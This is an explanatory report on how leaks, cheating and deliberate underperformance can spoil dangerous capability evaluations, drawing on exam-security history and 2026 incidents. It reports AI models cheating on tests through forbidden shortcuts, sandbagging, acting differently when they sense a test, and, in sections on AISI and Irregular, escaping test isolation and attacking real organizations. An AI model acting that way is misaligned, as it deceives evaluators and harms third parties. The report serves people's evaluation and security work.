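# Leaks, cheating and deliberate underperformance by participants in dangerous capability evaluations

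## Who takes part in these evaluations and how they can spoil them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside human control. AI developers run them on their own models before release, and government institutes and private firms run them from outside. Any person, company or software with inside access to a test can spoil its result, on purpose or by accident.

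The tests mostly measure ability rather than willingness. A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. Evaluators therefore often test with the safeguards off. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can disable developers' cyber filters when it tests their models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the team behind Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, tests copies of each release candidate with the refusals removed. Turning off safeguards is part of elicitation, which uses prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's best performance.

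Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, define a dangerous capability more widely, as a model's ability to take an attacker from hazardous knowledge, past the safeguards, to usable instructions. They score each stage separately. Across twelve commercial models, those with similar knowledge differed markedly in how well their safeguards withstood pressure, so a score on one stage is a poor guide to the others.

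### The forms a test can take

The cheapest form of evaluation is a set of questions that software can grade. Many of the questions are proxy tasks, meaning harmless tasks that need the same skills as a dangerous one. Making the questions public can cause contamination, which means that test items or answers are in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. Some evaluators use held-out items, which they keep secret so that nobody can prepare. Others publish the items with a canary string, a unique string that lets developers filter the files out of training data and lets outsiders check whether they did.

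Agent tasks give the model a goal and tools, which it can also use to cheat. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes these tasks as tests of whether a model can use tools over many turns to solve complex problems, such as finding a security flaw in software. In a typical cyber task, the model must find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", inside a practice network.

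In red-teaming, people try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that the developer can find its weaknesses. An uplift trial measures how much better people do with the system than without it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives an example from biology in which one group works on steps of a laboratory protocol with a frontier model, while a second group, the control arm, has only web search. The difference between the two groups' results is the estimate of added risk.

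### What depends on the result

Several large developers have published frameworks that name in advance the capabilities they would consider intolerable without strong safeguards. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, the tests establish whether a model has any of these capabilities, and the results inform decisions about safeguards and further development. A result can also determine how much more testing a model gets. A developer may start with cheap benchmarks, compare the scores with those of an older model, and run an expensive simulation of an attack only if the scores look worrying. An error at the first step can therefore mean that nobody runs the later tests. For Apertus, the safety and security lead makes a recommendation based on the test report, and the team then decides whether to release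 the model.

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies among the methods. A voluntary Code of Practice, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, offers one way to comply. A company that signs it may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and must otherwise take measures such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalls, begin on 2 August 2026.

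### The participants

Question writers know their own items and answers, and often those of colleagues whose work they review. A writer could sell items to a firm that supplies training data, but careless leaks are more common. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) notes that answers to BrowseComp, which tests web research and not dangerous capabilities, reached the public web through academic papers, blog posts and pages on a code-sharing site. Presumably the people who posted them were explaining their work.

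The human subjects of an uplift trial see the tasks and, outside the control arm, the model's answers. Most have little stake in the result beyond their pay, but they can bias it without meaning any harm to the study. Someone in the control arm who secretly uses a chatbot breaks the rules deliberately, but probably just wants to finish. The same is probably true of a volunteer who stops trying halfway through a long wet-lab trial.

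Red-teamers see a model's most harmful outputs and learn which methods produce them. If their pay or reputation depends on what they find, they have an incentive to exaggerate their findings. A red-teamer who hopes to use or sell a method later has a reason not to report it.

Contractors grade answers, work in laboratories and run servers. Most see only part of the test, and a careful organizer ensures this through compartmentalization, which means giving each participant only the material their task needs. That part can still be sensitive, since a grader usually needs the answer key. The EU Code's definition of insider threats includes spies, disgruntled staff, AI models themselves and accidental leakage. The Code calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might get access to an unreleased model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model), so a contractor who handles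 only the test questions could fall outside them.

Evaluators see more than any other participants, including the whole test, its answers, and often a model with its safeguards off. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how an evaluator with deep access learns to get past a model's safeguards and could leak that knowledge or, in an extreme case, use the unguarded model for an attack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely and the risks manageable, and they worry at least as much about evaluators who get too little access. For instance, AISI and the testing organization Apollo had less than a week with one Anthropic model, and an evaluator in a hurry can miss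 a capability. Commercial motives could also lead a firm to go easy on a developer it depends on for its next contract, or to find something alarming because it wants attention.

Careless evaluators can also do harm outside the test. AISI gave AI agents internet access for a cyber evaluation, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring.

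The developer has the model, the training data and usually the strongest interest in the outcome. A low score on a weapons test removes an obstacle to release, while a high score on a test of general skill is good advertising. A developer may also see the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the traditional dilemma, in which either the evaluator hands over the prompts and the developer might read them, or the developer hands over the model and risks its intellectual property. Sometimes the developer has paid for the test, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A developer can spoil a test without committing fraud. Test items can get into training data through a poor filter, and a team under deadline may stop looking for a capability it would rather not find.

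The last participant is the AI system under test, which receives every item it has to answer and, in agent tasks, whatever the surrounding software exposes. It isn't paid, but training may have rewarded it for high scores regardless of how it got them. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through out-of-scope or forbidden actions, and it found attempts in every model it had checked. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates for five models over 475 runs each, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Those figures date from July 2026 and may already be too high for current systems. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less on complex tasks.

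A model may also deliberately score low, meaning that it has the ability but something else, such as a cue that a test is under way, explains the low score. Calling this deliberate need not imply anything about the model's inner life.

### Three ways to fail

The first failure is a leak, in which a held-out item or its answer reaches a person or dataset that should not have it. The damage grows with the number of models and people the leak reaches. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could also be sensitive to share.

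A participant can also follow every rule and still leave knowing something hazardous. A red-teamer who has elicited a working answer, or an expert who has graded one, cannot unlearn it. Such an answer is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. This doesn't affect the score, so an accurate evaluation may still have slightly increased the risk of harm.

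The remaining failure is a false result, which can come from sandbagging or inflation. Sandbagging is when a model or person deliberately performs below their ability. Inflation is making a result look higher than the ability it is meant to measure. A leak often leads to inflation, but a red-teamer can also inflate a result by exaggerating.

### Why the direction of an error matters

A falsely low result can put a dangerous system on the market. Tests already miss dangerous capabilities even when nobody interferes with them. The Singapore Consensus cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users disguised the request, a flaw researchers discovered only after release. A falsely high result delays a safe system and costs its developer money. It also reduces trust, because people who have seen one false alarm will be slower to act on the next warning. The Frontier Model Forum treats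 falsely low results as worse, and notes that developers may lean towards extra testing for that reason. The EU Code requires a safety margin that allows for, among other things, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability.

Margins help only if they are larger than the errors, and a modest leak can produce a large error. Suppose a model can truly solve 40% of a 200-item test, or 80 items. Then 20 items of ordinary difficulty leak, and the model gets all of them right. It still solves 40% of the other 180, or 72, so it scores 92 out of 200, or 46%. If the developer has promised extra safeguards at a score of 45%, the leak triggers them even though the model's real ability has not changed.

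More generally, if *p* is the share of items the model can truly solve and *f* is the share that leaked, the expected score is *p* + *f*(1 − *p*). In this example, 17 leaked items are enough to cross the line. Weak models gain the most, since the same leak raises a true score of 10% to 19% but a true score of 90% only to 91%. The score also depends on which items leaked. It would have stayed at 40% if the model could already solve all 20, and reached 50% if it could solve none of them.

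Chance alone can also push a score over a threshold, though much less often. If the items are drawn at random from a large pool, a model with a true rate of 40% reaches 45% about 9% of the time on a clean test and about 65% of the time with the leak.

Lowering a score is just as easy as raising it. A model that can solve 100 of the 200 items needs to miss only 11 of those 100 to finish at 44.5%, below the threshold. Even if it tried its best, it would score that low about 7% of the time, so the score alone would be weak evidence of deliberate underperformance.

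Those numbers are invented, but measured inflation can be larger. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, or 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating.

An inflated score can also make a system look safer. Under the EU Code, a developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, it scores no higher than an older model that has already passed. Suppose the older model is the one whose score was inflated from 40% to 46%. A new model with an accurate score of 45% is more capable but scores lower, so it may escape outside evaluation. The same can happen in uplift trials. When people in the control arm secretly use AI, their results improve, the gap between the groups shrinks, and the system under test looks safer than it is.

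### What exams and clinical trials can teach

Organizers of standardized exams have long dealt with people who steal questions. They track item exposure, the share of test-takers who are shown a given question, because a question that many people have seen is more likely to have leaked. Clinical trial organizers have dealt with volunteers who skip doses, drop out or get the treatment elsewhere.

Neither comparison fits perfectly. Exam organizers can retire a stolen question, but a stolen recipe for a weapon stays dangerous. An evaluator can also ask a model the same question hundreds of times, each time from a clean start, whereas a human candidate would remember it. This makes odd patterns easier to find, but if the developer keeps the logs, the questions may end up in the next version's training data.

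Unlike a drug, which works the same way whether or not anyone is studying it, a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adds that a model may do this without mentioning the test in its output.

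## Vetting people and contractors, and binding them to secrecy

Organizers can lower the risk of a leak by vetting the people they let into an evaluation and making them promise secrecy. Governments already clear staff before showing them classified papers, and exam boards make candidates sign an agreement before they see a question.

### Checks before entry

An identity check confirms that people are who they claim to be, which matters more when they work remotely. A background check includes criminal records and past jobs. Participants also fill in a conflict-of-interest declaration, listing the investments, employers and relationships that could tempt them to distort a result or pass on what they see. Security clearance is more thorough, because government investigators look for debts, foreign ties and anything else that could expose someone to pressure. Premises may need approval too.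 For example, a British company generally needs a facility security clearance before it can keep material classified as SECRET on its own site.

Government institutes use the civil service's vetting system. In its job advertisements, AISI has asked for a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, the British government's basic check of identity, recent employment and right to work. It has also said it prefers people eligible for counter-terrorist clearance, and some posts need a higher clearance. The higher clearances usually require several years' residence in Britain, which rules out many foreign specialists.

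Companies put similar checks into their contracts. OpenAI's security terms require suppliers to verify the identity of employees and temporary workers. The terms also bar suppliers from using staff in war zones or in countries under comprehensive US sanctions, and allow OpenAI to run its own checks on suppliers' staff at any time.

For red-teaming and specialist tests, developers mostly invite people they already trust. OpenAI gave outside laboratories secure access to early versions of GPT-5 to test skills including offensive hacking and planning wet-lab work. Its biology bug bounties also restrict who can take part, whereas many ordinary software bounties are open to anyone. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single method that got past a model's safeguards on all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. Participants had to apply or be invited, and a confidentiality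 agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

Vetting is awkward when the company being tested does it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work inside OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. OpenAI must approve each of them and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, which removes one conflict, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which in other industries are gaps before someone may take a job that conflicts with their old one. A government clearance that every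 developer accepted would take the decision away from the company, but it would slow hiring.

Nobody seems to have measured how many leaks vetting prevents in AI evaluations. Vetting probably works best against impostors and people with a record of dishonesty. It does much less to guard against honest people who make mistakes or who develop a grievance after passing the checks.

### What a confidentiality agreement can and cannot do

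A confidentiality agreement, or NDA, specifies what information a person must keep secret and usually for how long. If the person breaks it, the organizer can sue for damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure. A contractor who has signed one also can't easily claim ignorance of the rules. Trade secret law generally protects only information whose owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, and signed agreements are good evidence of such steps. They can therefore help an organizer act against a buyer who knew the questions were stolen, even if the buyer signed nothing.

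The mathematicians who wrote questions for FrontierMath signed secrecy agreements, but such an agreement can't make a leaked item secret again. If a question writer posts a held-out item on a public site, a court may order its removal, but by then other people may have copied it into a training set. The organizer also has to prove who leaked it, which is hard if fifty people saw the same file. If the leaked material could help someone make a weapon, damages are poor compensation for the harm.

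The law also limits what an agreement can forbid. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. Companies also may not use agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some agreements have little to do with secrets. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested shares if they refused to sign a promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former staff from most of those promises.

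### When penalties deter

Exam boards have used penalties against leaks for decades. Candidates typically agree not to reproduce or discuss the questions, and the board owns the copyright, so it can sue people who never signed anything. In 2006 a federal court ordered a bar-exam coaching company to pay nearly $12 million for copying questions, some of which its staff had gathered by sitting the exam. In 2008 the owner of the GMAT, the business school entrance exam, won more than $2 million from the operator of a website that sold access to questions still in use. It also cancelled the scores of 84 people who had posted or seen those questions.

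Copyright, however, protects only the wording of a question, not the fact it tests, so someone who passes on only the idea behind a question is harder to sue. Cancelling a score is quicker than suing. Many candidate agreements let the exam board cancel a result if it doubts the score is valid, without having to prove that the candidate cheated. An evaluator could reserve the same right over a developer's result.

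The best-known sanctions on individuals came in June 2010, when the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) announced action against 139 doctors. It accused them of seeking or sharing exam questions through a review course and suspended some of their certificates for up to five years. It had also sued the course. One doctor who had shared questions later lost a copyright case before a jury.

These penalties are serious for a doctor, whose career depends on a licence and a reputation. Imposing them also required evidence of who did what. As a rough model, a penalty deters someone who weighs the gain against the risk if *pL* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is the loss if caught and *G* is the gain from leaking. Suppose a data firm offers a contractor $5,000 for a set of held-out questions. With a 2% chance of detection, the loss has to exceed $250,000 to outweigh the offer,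 but with a 50% chance it only has to exceed $10,000. A specialist doctor could lose $250,000 through a suspension. A part-time grader on a short contract has much less to lose, and a developer on another continent may decide that suing the grader is hardly worthwhile.

So organizers may gain more from making leaks traceable than from writing harsher contracts. Local custom also affects whether people keep their agreements. CNN reported in January 2012 that radiology trainees across the United States had for years memorized board questions and passed them on to the next class, although they had agreed not to. Many saw this as ordinary preparation. Unenforced threats are unlikely to change such a habit.

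Heavy penalties can also backfire. Someone who shares the wrong folder by accident may hide the mistake if reporting it could end their career, so the organizer learns of the leak late or not at all. A sensible policy would punish selling information and concealing leaks severely, and treat prompt reports of accidents leniently.

### Contractors and a shared vendor

Some of the clearest recent leaks in the AI industry came from data-labelling firms, which hire many people to write and grade material for AI companies. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, one of the largest, had kept work for clients such as Meta, Google and xAI in public documents that anyone with the link could open, including some marked confidential. Mercor, another supplier of expert contractors, confirmed in spring 2026 that it had been attacked through a compromised open-source tool, and Wired reported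 that Meta paused work with the firm. Neither case is known to have exposed items from a dangerous capability evaluation. But the same kind of firm may write or grade such items, and an NDA with each worker would not have prevented either leak.

The most serious contractor failure of 2026 occurred in cyber evaluations that Irregular, a security company, built for several AI developers. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, and models attacked real organizations' systems as if they were part of the exercise. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and took full responsibility.

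On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own records two days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed separate incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and urged other developers to run similar reviews. Two of the three affected organizations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

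By 7 August OpenAI and Meta had also acknowledged incidents in Irregular's tests. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the firm whether other clients were affected, and a spokesperson declined to answer because the investigation was still going on. Google confirmed its case in mid-September. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that by then Irregular had confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. The public had spent seven weeks reading about what looked like separate failures. These accounts don't make clear whether Anthropic's review or Irregular's warning came first.

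Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out a set of tests that turned out to have internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records requested by METR, an outside organization that tests AI models. They found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

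EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the firm corrected this the same day, presumably the day it found out. Constantin dates the incidents to May, and Anthropic's fourth incident goes back to January, so the fault must have lasted or recurred for about four months.

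Constantin reads the affair as a failure of supplier management more than a sign of what the models can do. That seems right about the cause, though the models did cause real harm once they had the opportunity. Sharing a vendor also makes developers more likely to have errors at the same time. Suppose each vendor has a 5% chance of an undetected fault in a given year. If four developers use four independent vendors, the chance that at least one developer is affected is about 19%, but the chance that all four are is only about 1 in 160,000. If they share one vendor, both chances are 5%. A fault is then less likely to occur, but it affects all four developers, and comparing their results won't expose it.

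The scores could also be wrong, because a model with an open connection might look up a solution, or might attack the wrong target and fail a task it could have solved. Better vetting of Irregular's staff would not have helped much, since nothing suggests that anyone there acted in bad faith. It would have been more useful for the contracts to require that someone else check the isolation before each test, and that Irregular immediately tell every client about a fault that may affect them. Only Irregular was in a position to see that the four companies had the same problem, and ordinary client confidentiality gives a vendor a reason to keep quiet.

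### Secrecy against disclosure

A promise of secrecy protects test items, but it can also keep the public from hearing that a test was poor or that a company ignored its result. Participants who think a company is using secrecy unfairly have sometimes broken their promises in protest. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with it. Their open letter complained that about 300 artists were doing unpaid testing and publicity for a very valuable company, and that OpenAI had to approve any video before they could share it. OpenAI said that participation was voluntary and suspended early access after about three hours, which it could do because the model ran on its own computers. Sora was a creative product and the artists exposed no dangerous test, but they broke the rules even though they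 had passed OpenAI's selection.

OpenAI parted ways with three researchers and said an investigation had confirmed breaches of its policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 1 October 2026). The three had allegedly shared such information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Sinkewicz (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

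The researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni answered in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which they deny that they leaked to the press or went beyond their jobs. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the letter describes internal policies that were still taking shape during the work. Balesni was working with people at other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor. By their account, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, but the IT department failed to do it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

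Both accounts could be partly true. People can break a written policy while following what everyone around them treats as normal, especially during an emergency. OpenAI has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge, though companies have legitimate reasons to keep personnel files private. If Wang's description is accurate, her dismissal gives other employees a reason to keep quiet about their own accidents. The three also asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organizations, a reasonable request whoever is right about the dismissals. They feared that the company would use the affair to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of four embedded assessors.

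### Protected disclosure and tiered access

One proposed remedy is to protect people who disclose a danger through an agreed channel. In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization. The EU's whistleblower directive already protects contractors and suppliers' workers as well as employees, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

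Such whistleblower protection would have covered little of what happened in these cases. The Sora artists were complaining about pay and control, which are not safety hazards. Korbak and his colleagues say they were doing their ordinary jobs with outside partners, so they needed a clear rule about working contacts more than whistleblower protection. That protection would better suit an engineer at a testing vendor who noticed that a client was hiding an incident, provided the law covered both the engineer and the kind of incident. A report that a model gives useful weapons advice may have to include some of that advice, so the reporting channel has to end with someone who has the clearance to read it.

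Tiered access instead addresses how much an evaluator needs to see. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
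| AL2 | Also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the result |

More access makes a missed danger less likely but a leak more harmful, so safeguards should increase with access. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries use, including accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, reading rooms and escorts. They concede that these measures take staff time that developers may not have. The access levels also leave out a risk that the Irregular affair exposed, which is that a vendor running the test environment can do great damage even if it has no access to a model's internals. Organizers should therefore base the level of vetting on what participants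 control as well as what they can read.

OpenAI's embedded assessments are a trial of deeper access. Developers had promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the promise might achieve little without enough access, resources and influence on decisions. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for deeper access on the grounds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

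The assessors got narrower access. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with their raw reasoning and many transcripts of past runs. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with staff who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

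OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models. However, Transluce can say publicly if these limits meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the complete report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right for its six evaluators, who will spend four months inside the company. These terms are better than an ordinary NDA because readers can find out that something is missing, even when they can't find out what. Transluce has also promised to report which requests for further access OpenAI granted and which it refused.

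## Limiting how much of the test any one person sees

People who pass every check and sign every agreement still remember what they saw, so organizers also limit how many held-out items each participant sees and how much a group could piece together by comparing notes. In 1994, for example, a test-preparation company rebuilt most of a major exam from memory.

### The Kaplan case

In November 1993 the Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced a computerized version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for admission to graduate school. The new version adapts to the candidate, giving a harder question after a right answer, so it needs only about half as many questions as the paper version. Because candidates could take it on almost any day, ETS had to keep reusing questions. Drawing on court documents, FairTest, a group critical of standardized testing, reports in *ETS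 and Test Cheating* that ETS used a single pool of questions until September 1994 and a second one for the next three months, although it had told New York's state senate that it used many pools at once.

In the second half of 1994, 22 employees of Kaplan, which sells coaching for the GRE, took the computerized test, according to the judge in a later lawsuit (Motz, 1997, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*). Four went in August and saw the first pool of questions. The other 18 went between late October and early December, and from their memories Kaplan compiled a list of about 200 questions then in use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), Kaplan put this at 70% to 80% of the questions, which implies a pool of roughly 250 to 290. The president of ETS, which runs the test, allegedly replied that the questions were old.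 Kaplan then sent two more employees, who found the same questions still in use.

ETS suspended the test for the last week of December and offered it for only two or three weeks a month from February to August 1995. It began rotating question pools, wrote new pools faster, and promised to show each question to a smaller share of candidates. It also studied how easily people memorize questions and how much advance knowledge raises a score. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995) reports that ETS delayed ending the paper test by two years. Kaplan claimed credit for the delay, while ETS said it wanted to give students more flexibility.

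ETS sued Kaplan within weeks of thanking it. Motz dismissed the claims for fraud and breach of contract because ETS had asked for no damages under them. He also doubted that the confidentiality statement bound anyone, since people could register by phone and first see it on test day, after their fee had become non-refundable. (An AI evaluator can avoid this problem by collecting signatures before anyone commits time or money.) The copyright claim was stronger. Motz wrote that Kaplan would have done nothing wrong by telling ETS about the flaw, but it had also hired a publicity firm, written to the deans of 80 universities and advertised its success. He left the question of fair use for trial, but the two sides settled first, in January 1998. Viadero (1998), in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*, reports that Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and never again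 to memorize and reproduce ETS's questions.

The case is good evidence of what an organized group can do, but weak evidence of how often candidates cheated. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*, Kaplan concedes that it never had evidence that any student did. Kaplan also told reporters that it had done nothing a normal student couldn't do, which is hard to reconcile with sending expert test-takers to nine cities. Kaplan was behind on computerized courses, so it had a reason to make the new test look bad. Still, the flaw was real, and a year before the launch two ETS test developers had warned that a group might memorize parts of the question pool and combine them.

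### The arithmetic of pooled memory

Suppose a pool holds *M* items and each of *N* people recalls *k* of them, drawn at random. One person fails to recall a given item with probability 1 − *k*/*M*. If people recall items independently, all *N* of them miss it with probability (1 − *k*/*M*)^*N*. The expected share of the pool that the group exposes is therefore

1 − (1 − *k*/*M*)^*N*

Twenty people who each recall 10 items from a pool of 500 expose about 33% of it, and 60 people expose about 70%. Each new recruit adds less, because others have already exposed more of what they remember. The first 20 people contribute about 166 items, the next 20 about 111 and the next 20 about 74. Exposing 90% of the pool takes 114 people.

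A group can distort a score without leaking most of the pool. If a third of the items leak, a candidate who can solve 40% of the items without leaked answers will score about 60%. Participants can also expose more items by photographing them than by recalling them. If each of the 20 people photographs 30 items instead of recalling 10, the exposed share rises from 33% to 71%. For a contractor working unsupervised at home, it is safer to assume that *k* is the number of items they were shown.

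The formula treats every question as equally easy to steal, although people remember some better than others. To test whether this matters, Chuah (2005), in *Conspiracy Theory*, measured which questions people remembered and simulated theft with and without those differences. The estimated rise in scores was nearly the same in both cases. Even a small group of thieves could significantly raise the scores of weaker candidates.

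A more serious problem is that adaptive tests don't draw items at random. They use the best items most often, so those items leak first and are also the ones the next candidate is most likely to get. Under the formula, Kaplan's 18 employees would have needed to recall only about 20 questions each to expose three quarters of a 270-question pool. They probably needed to recall more than that, because they kept seeing the same questions.

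### How exam boards limit exposure

The simplest defence is a larger pool. Going from 500 questions to 1,000 cuts the share of the pool that 20 people expose from 33% to 18%. But it requires writing and trying out another 500 questions, and an adaptive test may leave most of them unused.

Parallel forms are different versions of a test with matching content and difficulty. *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation*, from a technical bulletin on the US military's enlistment test, describes their use in the paper and computerized versions of that test. The paper version had six forms, each with different questions in the parts that decide whether someone can enlist, so one candidate in six saw any given question in those parts. The computerized version has two forms, which the developers built by pairing questions that measure about equally well and putting one from each pair in each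 form. To match the paper version, they aimed to show each question in the parts that decide enlistment to at most a third of the people taking its form, or a sixth of all candidates.

Exam boards also retire items or rotate them out for a while. Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006) found in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* that theft could do very severe damage, especially when the thieves took the test soon after a pool of items came into use. A list of items stolen early stays useful until the pool is withdrawn, and ETS left its first pool in place for more than ten months.

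Splitting one pool into several doesn't always help. Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, work out when it does. A simple example shows why it depends on how the thieves are spread across the pools. Suppose an organizer divides 500 items into five pools of 100, and 20 thieves again recall 10 items each. If they all happen to get the same pool, they expose 88% of it and none of the other four. A later candidate who is equally likely to get any of the five pools will recognize about 18% of the questions on average, compared with 33% with a single pool. But if four thieves get each pool, they expose 34% of all five, which is slightly worse than with no split. Rotation therefore works best against thieves who all come in the same few weeks, as most of Kaplan's did.

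Sympson–Hetter exposure control, named after the two researchers who developed it for the military test, limits how often the computer shows each question. Without it, an adaptive test always picks the question that tells it most about a person of the candidate's estimated ability. Everyone starts with the same estimate, so everyone gets the same first question, and the second is one of only two. An early remedy chose the first question at random from the best five, the second from the best four, and so on. This made the sequence harder to predict but still overused the best questions. The Sympson–Hetter method goes further:

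1. The organizer sets a cap, such as 20% of candidates.
2. A computer simulates the test on a large number of imaginary candidates (1,900 for the military test) and counts how often it selects each item.
3. An item selected more often than the cap allows gets a probability of being shown, equal to the cap divided by its selection rate. An item selected for 60% of candidates gets 20/60, so the computer shows it only one time in three when it comes up. Items under the cap get a probability of 1.
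4. The simulation runs again with these probabilities, because holding back one item makes the computer choose others more often. The cycle repeats until no item goes much above the cap.
5. In the real test, the computer draws a random number each time it selects an item. If the number is too high, it sets that item aside for the rest of the candidate's test and considers the next best one.

Second-best questions measure ability less precisely, so the test has to be longer or less accurate, but the loss can be small. Eggen (2001), in *Overexposure and underexposure of items in computerized adaptive testing*, simulated a Dutch pass-fail test with a bank of 680 mathematics questions. With no limit on how often a question could be used, the test averaged 27.6 questions and 95.1% of decisions were right, but 68% of candidates saw the most-used question. Capping each question's use at 25% of candidates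 raised the average length to 28.4 questions, and 94.6% of decisions were right, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing questions at random would have spread their use most evenly, but the test then averaged 33.7 questions and only 91.0% of decisions were right.

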